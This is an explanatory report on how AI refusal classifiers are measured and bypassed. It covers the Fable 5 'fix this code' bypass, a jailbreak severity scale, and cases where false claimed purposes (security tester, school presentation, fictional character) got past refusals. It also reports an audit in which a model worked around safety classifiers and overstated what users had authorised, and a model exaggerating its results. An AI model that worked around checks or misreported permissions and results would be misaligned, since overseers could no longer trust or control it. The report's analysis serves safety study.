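Repeated blocks of this kind also distort the statistics. Suppose the first of 20 requests in a session contains a sentence that the classifier wrongly flags. A user who keeps switching back to Fable 5 could be blocked 20 times, which would count as 20 blocks in a per-request rate and as 1 in a per-session rate. If she stays with the weaker model, the block counts once in both rates, even though Fable 5 answered none of her questions.

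OpenAI's restrictions can extend beyond one conversation. According to Vaughan, OpenAI may reroute everything a Codex user sends until the user gets trusted access or the restriction ends. If a business that builds on OpenAI's models hasn't given each of its users an identifier, one person's suspicious requests could lead OpenAI to temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access to certain models, including for colleagues who have never asked about security. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

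### Why misses are harder to count

Deployment data measure false positives much better than misses. Users whose harmless requests are blocked have a reason to complain, and Anthropic provides a feedback button for this, but users who receive a dangerous answer have a strong reason not to report it.

Missed harmful requests are also hard to find because they are rare. If 10 of a million requests were harmful, the invented classifier from earlier, with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, would block about 510 requests. A small team could read all of those to find the mistakes. But the classifier would miss only one harmful request in every two million requests on average, and that one would be among the harmless requests it let through. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a miss. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about six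 million. Even if she read a missed request, its wording alone might not show that it was harmful.

A low refusal rate is therefore no evidence of good coverage, since a classifier that blocked nothing would have a rate of zero. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks doesn't show good coverage either, because fallbacks would fall whether the classifier had become better at telling requests apart or more lenient. The evidence about misses comes from Anthropic's separate check on harmful and dual-use research.

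Complaints don't capture every false positive either. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code showed a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a user could easily overlook it.

### Going back over old traffic

A developer can find some of the requests a live classifier misses by reviewing stored conversations. The review has more time than the classifier, so it can use a slower, more capable model and compare what one account asked on different days. Anthropic requires Fable users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, which makes this kind of review possible.

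A review can also help to estimate how many misses remain. Suppose that the live classifier catches 40 harmful requests in a month. Reviewers who don't know its verdicts then find 20 harmful requests in the same traffic, 16 of which the classifier had caught. This suggests that the classifier's recall is about

16 ÷ 20 = 80%,

so there were about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 harmful requests in total and 10 of them got through. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It works only if the two checks are independent. If both overlook the same well-disguised requests, which is likely when a developer trains them on similar examples, the real number of misses is higher.

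In September 2026, Anthropic published a collection of case studies on how people had misused its current models. Campbell (2026) reported on the collection in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Tom's Guide covered the same work under a more cautious headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. If Claude helped these researchers before Anthropic stopped them, its safeguards had let some of their requests through. But nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases, because the number of similar cases Anthropic didn't find is unknown.

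Developers cannot review conversations they have not stored, and OpenAI does not retain data from some organisations that use its models. Review also happens after the user has received the answer, so it cannot directly prevent harm from that answer. The developer can still close the account and train the classifier on what it found.

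## The June 2026 case of Claude Fable 5

In the best-documented case of a request getting past a refusal classifier, researchers at Amazon found that Claude Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. Within days of their report, the US government had restricted the model and Anthropic had withdrawn it for everyone.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

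On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it had first told Anthropic about the problem. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

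Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

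The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, and so applied to many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

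### Reviewing code and fixing it

Amazon's report is not public. Apart from its authors, its only known readers are staff at Anthropic, government officials, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report for her opinion. She wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Most of the public detail therefore comes from her and Anthropic, who both opposed the controls.

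By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 did so. She told the Washington Examiner that the report described no new vulnerabilities in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

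A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who compares the original code with the repaired version can see what changed. Asking a model to fix flaws therefore reveals much the same information as asking it to find them, although the requests sound different.

Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris describes the output as scripts for testing patches. Both descriptions could be accurate, because testing a patch often requires triggering the original flaw.

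It is hard to say whether the classifier missed something its rules covered. Anthropic published its four tiers of cyber work only after the model returned, so outsiders can't check what the rules were in June. Under the published tiers, fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign, while finding flaws that other models can't easily find is high-risk. A request to fix unspecified flaws in code could belong in either tier, depending on what the model finds.

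### The government's and Amazon's reading

Most public information about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed officials, and Amazon hasn't explained its own reasoning. Sources told Axios that Amazon had shown how to reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. On this reading, Fable 5 was safe to sell only because its classifiers kept ordinary users from reaching Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and a trivial change of wording had bypassed them.

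Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could do this within days of the release, foreign adversaries could too. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that another security researcher had claimed a jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

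Amazon's researchers found no new flaws, but that doesn't refute this argument. Known and planted flaws are the responsible choice for such a test, since a new flaw in real software could put its users at risk. If asking for a repair got the model to reveal easy flaws, the same request might also have gotten it to reveal hard ones that only a model like Mythos 5 could find. Nobody has published a test of this. There was other evidence of weakness. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

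A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. How fair this criticism is depends partly on when Anthropic learned of the problem, which is still unclear.

Export controls were an odd remedy, though. If Anthropic had been able to apply them as written, they would have stopped a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restricting exports of advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent process with clear rules. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. These are good objections to how the government acted, but they don't show that the bypass was harmless.

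### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard, but says they reached only the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless. To support this, it gave the same work to weaker models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

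If these results are right, Amazon's method gave an attacker only what was already available elsewhere. Anthropic had blocked the review request out of caution, so a user who bypassed the block received something the company didn't consider dangerous. In its first statement, quoted by the Washington Examiner, Anthropic also said that other public models could find these flaws without a bypass.

This is good evidence about the flaws described in the report, but weaker evidence about the method. Publicly known vulnerabilities may appear in a model's training data, so a weak model could recognise one that it couldn't have discovered. The planted flaws don't have this problem, but nobody outside knows how difficult they were. A better test would be to ask Fable 5, with its June safeguards, to fix code containing new flaws that weaker models miss.

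About 100 security professionals defended Fable 5 on different grounds in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. Kahn quotes them as saying that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic, by contrast, describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, blocking vulnerability searches on Fable 5 never protected much. But if Anthropic is right and the bypass reached abilities that only Mythos 5 has, it could matter a great deal.

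Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the number of signatures on the letter is not evidence about the report's contents. The letter was mainly about what other models can do, which the signatories could still speak about from experience.

### Moussouris's reading

Moussouris thinks Fable 5 gave the right answer to a defensive request. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and she calls helping with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. In her view, there was no bypass, and if Fable 5 made a mistake, it was refusing the review.

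Programmers often ask for a repair because they don't know what is wrong. A model that fixed only the flaws its user had already found would save much less work, and would be least useful to teams that know little about security. Moussouris also argued that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, so a restriction on Fable 5 would delay defenders without stopping attackers.

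She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". The requests could still have been defensive, as she believes, because people with different aims can send identical requests. But a thief can ask a model to fix stolen code, and Kahn points out an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities.

Moussouris replies that defenders gain more than attackers, who can use other models anyway. This argument is convincing for flaws that other models can find, but less so for flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, because an attacker would have no other model to use and the software's users might not install a patch in time.

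The three sides disagree about what Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked, though none seriously disputes what the model did with the code. Anthropic has the best evidence on the flaws in the report, since weaker models could find them too. The government's worry about harder flaws is reasonable but untested. Moussouris explains most convincingly why people send such requests, but that explanation can't establish how much a rare malicious user could gain.

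### The replacement classifier

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

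The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on a method it was trained to catch, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles other ways of asking. The technique also involved more than one request, and the classifier would count as blocking it by stopping any essential part. Fable 5 may therefore have continued to fix a lot of vulnerable code. A classifier that blocked every request to fix code would have made the model useless for programming.

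The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so it is hard to judge the fix. If attackers are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt far more programmers than attackers.

If Anthropic's reading is correct, the repair did little for security. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it, so an attacker might still get the same answer. A programmer with a hard problem would lose the better model's help. The repair is easier to justify as a precaution against the harder flaws that worried the government, or as a way to get Fable 5 back to its users.

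### Whether the repair harmed defenders

Before the repair, Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse at defence. If the 99% figure is right, her first claim was wrong, at least for the method in the report. Anthropic's admission about coding and debugging supports her second claim. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that exactly what she had warned about had happened.

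The repair can't have caused all the complaints from defenders, because Fable 5 was already blocking harmless security work when it came out. SC Media reported security researcher Matt Suiche's comment that even asking the model to write secure code set off its safeguards. Without false-positive rates from before and after the repair, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it increased the blocking of harmless requests.

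Anthropic's later policy is stronger evidence for her view. Opus 5, which came out on July 24 according to the security company MindFort, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic let all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities. This was a fairly small step, because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Extending the permission to Fable 5.1 in September was a bigger step, because Anthropic found that model at least as good as Mythos 5 in its cyber tests.

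| Request | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 from July 1 | Fable 5.1 from September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review source code for flaws | Refused in Amazon's test | Allowed for some flaws, with many blocks as a safety margin | Allowed |
| Fix the same code | Answered in Amazon's test | Amazon's technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Allowed |
| Write a working exploit | Meant to be blocked | Meant to be blocked | Meant to be blocked |

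Under the September rules, Fable 5.1 should accept the review that Fable 5 refused in June. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This drop may not be due to better training, because Anthropic was no longer trying to block searches of source code, and a classifier with less to block usually makes fewer mistakes. Moussouris's main point still holds, because no developer has shown that it can block such searches without hindering defensive work.

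Anthropic's earlier rule let Fable 5 help find any flaw that other widely available models could find. Those models kept improving over the summer, so some of the later loosening would have followed from that rule alone. The policy change therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic came to agree with her.

One of Moussouris's two further predictions was that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would be left behind. Anthropic offers Claude Security to its Enterprise customers and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. These measures help many defenders, but defenders still need approval to direct a Mythos model themselves.

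The other was that every US developer would now feel pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. One outside test suggests that not all their models were hard to misuse by the end of July, despite any such pressure. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test measured resistance to jailbreaks, and a model that is easy to jailbreak can still refuse too many harmless requests.

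### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither the government nor Anthropic had an agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published an early version in July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
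|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
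| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with AI models. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation if it produced work that would impress an expert but was very difficult to operate.

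If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer calculates

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

and converts the total into a level. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant four times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

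Scorers can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is new and affects half the internet. Anthropic names a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise the level.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of its jailbreak rating scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates an example of SQL injection, a common database attack, as CJS-0 if the example comes from ordinary tutorials.

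### The same output at different dates

A jailbreak's rating can fall over time even if the model's output stays the same. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that finds it today is rated CJS-0.

Time can also push a rating up. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and take a jailbreak with these invented scores:

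| Date | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester reports it in confidence | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Total of 8 |
| Somebody posts it online | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Total of 12 |
| Other tools catch up | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | CJS-0 |

This makes sense if the goal is to decide how urgently to respond, because a developer has more time to deal with a secret jailbreak, and one that only repeats what free tools can do needs little response. But a rating without a date can mislead. Permanently closing a case on the grounds that the jailbreak adds nothing today is also risky, since the same technique might unlock something new in the developer's next model.

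The scale incorporates most of Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report. Asking a model to fix code takes very little skill, and newspapers have printed the method, so it would score high on ease and discoverability. But if weaker models could do everything in the report, the method has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0. An official who considered any bypass of a Mythos-class model's safeguards a threat could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and still reject the rule that produces this rating.

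The zero rule also creates a problem for careful testers who demonstrate a technique only on known flaws that scanners already detect. Such a demonstration shows no capability gain, so the technique would get the lowest rating even if it also worked on flaws that nobody else could find. To avoid this, scorers would have to try it on harder material before rating it zero, and the person who reports a jailbreak may have neither the time nor the access to do that.

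Software security already has a standard rating of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for scoring jailbreaks from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. The CVSS base score describes lasting features of a flaw, and separate measures cover changes such as the appearance of a public exploit. Anthropic's draft instead begins with a comparison with other tools, which changes over time and can override everything else.

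In September, Anthropic used the scale's terms when it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Read literally, this does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the July draft's main ideas seem to have gained support beyond the company and its partners.

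Agreeing on the axes doesn't settle who does the scoring. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and he has many contacts in the industry. Even so, he writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Amazon's report led to a similar dispute about severity, and the main published comparison with weaker models came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

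## Other documented cases in which a claimed purpose or context changed the answer

In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's researchers got a different answer by asking for a different task. A user can also request the same task but give a different account of who is asking and why. In three cases from 2025, hackers said they were security testers, researchers using teenage accounts said they were preparing a presentation, and a boy, according to his parents' lawsuit, said he was inventing a character. All three happened before Anthropic released the Fable models and their classifiers, and the refusals these users got past seem to have come mostly from the models' own training.

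### Hackers who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

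The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave the tasks to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the software, not Claude, kept track of how the tasks fitted together.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes. The false claim in such a session may take up a sentence or two at the start. The model and its tools produce almost everything after that, and a real penetration test would produce much the same text.

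Anthropic says the role-play overcame Claude's training to avoid harmful behaviour. It doesn't mention a classifier blocking any of the requests. Its monitoring eventually detected the attack because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified victims and the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

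It is hard to tell how much the false identity contributed. If each task looked legitimate alone, Claude might have carried out many of them without it. Sending the same tasks without the story would have settled this, but Anthropic reports no such test. The answer matters because false identities and divided work need different remedies. Anthropic's 2026 rules for Fable 5 largely deal with false identities, since they prohibit exploit writing whatever the user claims, but they do much less about divided work.

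This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic has logs that nobody else has, and a company has little reason to invent a serious misuse of its own product. But it published no transcripts and named no victims, so outsiders can't check the details. It also had some interest in showing how capable Claude is and in urging security teams to use AI, as it does at the end of the account. To its credit, it reports that Claude often exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

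### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three imaginary 13-year-olds. Its researchers asked 20 prepared questions from each account, in conversations of up to two hours. One account's questions concerned suicide and self-harm, another's eating disorders, and the third's drugs and alcohol. When the model, GPT-4o, refused, the researchers said the request was for a friend or a presentation, and it then gave answers they considered harmful. After that, they rarely had to repeat the claimed purpose. Of the 60 questions, 45 led to a harmful answer.

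The group's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a different test. Researchers sent the same 60 questions to the model 20 times each through OpenAI's API and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 66% for eating disorders. These requests didn't go through the teenage accounts, so the 53% doesn't describe what a 13-year-old would get. It also doesn't measure how well the claimed purposes worked.

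The average also hides a sharp division. For 24 of the 60 questions, none of the 20 replies was harmful, which accounts for 480 harmless replies. The other 36 questions produced

638 ÷ (36 × 20) ≈ 89%

harmful replies. GPT-4o therefore handled some of the questions reliably and failed on the rest almost every time. The group's head, Imran Ahmed, called the guardrails "completely ineffective", as Euronews (2025) reported, which is too strong for the first group of questions and about right for the second.

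The replies to any one question were so alike that asking it 20 times added little information. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all 1,200 replies were independent, but it is about 11 points if each question is treated as a single observation. Even the larger margin is valid only if the questions were a random sample, and the researchers chose them to fit the three characters.

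The conversations produced harmful answers to 45 questions and the API to 36, although the API had 20 chances to answer each question. The claimed purposes could explain the difference, since the researchers could push back after a refusal only in conversation. But the conversation history may also have mattered, and ChatGPT's system prompt may have made the model more compliant, as the researchers suggest. Isolating the effect of a claim would require asking each question many times with it and many times without it.

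The group's own staff decided which answers were harmful, using a broad definition that included any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. Some of the questions would be ordinary coming from most people, such as one about foods that help with stress, so a perfect system wouldn't have refused all 60. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided a detailed, personalised plan. The review supports the group's description of the replies but doesn't confirm its count.

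Most of the refusals seem to have come from the model. ChatGPT occasionally flagged a question as a possible breach of its content policy, which suggests a separate classifier, but in the example the group gives, the answer still arrived a few minutes later. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to work on such conversations. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, but by then it was also facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, so the controls can't be credited to the test alone.

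### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT at first resisted one of his questions about suicide methods and offered crisis resources, but gave him the information when he said he was building a character. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had already offered to help if his questions were for a piece of writing, and argues that this taught him how to get past its safeguards.

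According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, but never stopped a conversation. Of those messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, so a system that blocked at 50% would have intervened many times. The complaint also says the system missed an image in the final conversation, scoring it 0%. But the classifier recognised the subject in most of the flagged messages, and the system lacked a rule that made a high score stop the conversation or bring in a person.

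Blocking may not be the right rule here. A biologist who gets a refusal loses some time, but a person in despair may have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI's instructions from May 2024, as quoted in the complaint, told the model to give such users space "to feel heard and understood". The family's lawyers see this as a way of keeping people engaged, and point out that OpenAI's earlier rules required a refusal. Readers can accept OpenAI's reason for continuing to talk and still think the system should have withheld the dangerous information, which is a much narrower restriction than blocking.

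The lawyers also say that under OpenAI's rules, the model was to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. If so, a model that accepted the story about a character was roughly following those rules.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argues the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. They call this misuse because the terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed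 to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

The two sides disagree less about what happened than about who is responsible. OpenAI's defence depends on a disguised purpose having got past the safeguards, which is close to what the family alleges. This is a weak excuse for a developer that knows it can happen, particularly when the user is 16. Whether the answers caused his death is a separate and much harder question.

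Public evidence about the conversations is incomplete. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The complaint's evidence about long conversations is easier to assess because it comes from OpenAI's own publications. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in tests with a single prompt, but 73.5% in OpenAI's later tests with several turns. The tests may have differed in other ways, so length alone might not explain the whole drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A false purpose may therefore work better late in a conversation than at the start, although neither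 test measured that.

Since then, OpenAI has let parents limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs of distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. The alerts can work whether or not the model believes a user's story, as long as the system still recognises the distress behind it. None of the announcements explains how ChatGPT should now treat a claim that a question is for fiction.

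No jury has yet weighed the allegations, and the litigation is still growing. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), including Raine (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. Their complaints also describe some of the guardrails as easy to get around (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

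### Cases without a success rate

None of these cases shows how often a false purpose works. Anthropic wrote about the espionage campaign because it had succeeded in places. It would have had little to write about a group that gave up after the first refusal, and nothing about one that nobody detected. The Raine conversations became public because a boy died. Three known successes could have come from ten attempts or ten million. The campaign group's test does give a success rate, but only for questions the group picked, asked by people who kept trying after a refusal.

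Anthropic tested this directly and reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 that academic, historical and fictional framings made the model somewhat more compliant with harmful requests. The test ran without the production classifiers, so it measures trained refusal, as in the three cases. A separate audit of Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, found it somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A stated purpose therefore still made some difference in another company's model more than a year after GPT-4o's failures.

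Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved both results. A company that builds on the API and writes its own system prompt may not get that benefit.

The audit also found that, in rare cases during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks while trying to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. A classifier overseeing an agent therefore can't assume that the agent's statements about permission are accurate, even when the user is honest.

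### When a stated purpose deserves belief

Models would be much worse if they ignored what users say about themselves. A nurse asking about overdoses needs a different answer from a worried parent, and most people who say they are writing a crime novel are writing one. Users also give their reasons because a good answer often depends on them.

A stated purpose is evidence, and its strength depends on who tends to state it:

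odds of harm after the claim = odds before × (share of harmful users who make the claim ÷ share of harmless users who make it)

Suppose 1,000 people ask a sensitive question and 20 of them mean harm. Half of the other 980 mention a professional reason. At first, only 2 of the 20 invent one, but all 20 do once they learn that it works.

| | Users who give a reason | Harmful share | Users who give none | Harmful share |
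|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trick is known | 492 | 0.4% | 508 | 3.5% |
| After it is known | 510 | 3.9% | 490 | 0% |

Before many people learn to give false reasons, a model is right to be less strict with people who give a reason. Afterwards, people who give a reason are riskier as a group than those who don't, even though 490 of the 510 are telling the truth. The claim loses its value as evidence because models are less strict with people who make it. More training on old conversations won't help, because in those conversations the claim still indicated lower risk.

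The minimum-error argument applies to an unsupported claim as well as to the request that follows it, because an impostor can type the same sentence as a real tester. Details such as a client's name or a contract make lying more work, but a language model can now write a convincing contract in seconds.

Other messages in a conversation can be evidence against a claimed purpose. If the complaint in Raine is accurate, one sentence about a character outweighed months of messages in which the boy had said he wanted to die. A classifier would have needed to read more than the latest exchange to detect the contradiction. One of OpenAI's newer safeguards combines warning signs across conversations, which makes it possible to detect such contradictions.

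It is also sensible for a model to be more reluctant to believe a claim that would make it less careful than one that would make it more careful, even when both are equally likely to be true. If a user says that she is 13 and the model becomes more careful, a lie only gets her a duller answer. If she says that the question is for a presentation and the model becomes less careful, a lie could get her hurt. In the campaign group's test, ChatGPT did nearly the opposite, giving dangerous answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds once the researchers mentioned a presentation.

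When a user's claim would justify less caution, a developer can avoid having to judge the user's honesty by asking whether the answer would be acceptable if the claim were false. A novelist can write a convincing scene about a character's despair without working details of a method, and a school presentation on self-harm doesn't need instructions. The model can help with either and leave out the dangerous part, whoever is asking. Anthropic's classifier training works similarly, in that a harmful example keeps its label even when it is disguised, for instance as fiction.

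This approach fails when an honest user needs the same thing a dishonest one wants. A safe version of an exploit would be useless to a hired penetration tester, so a developer that wants to help her has to vet her or risk helping an attacker.
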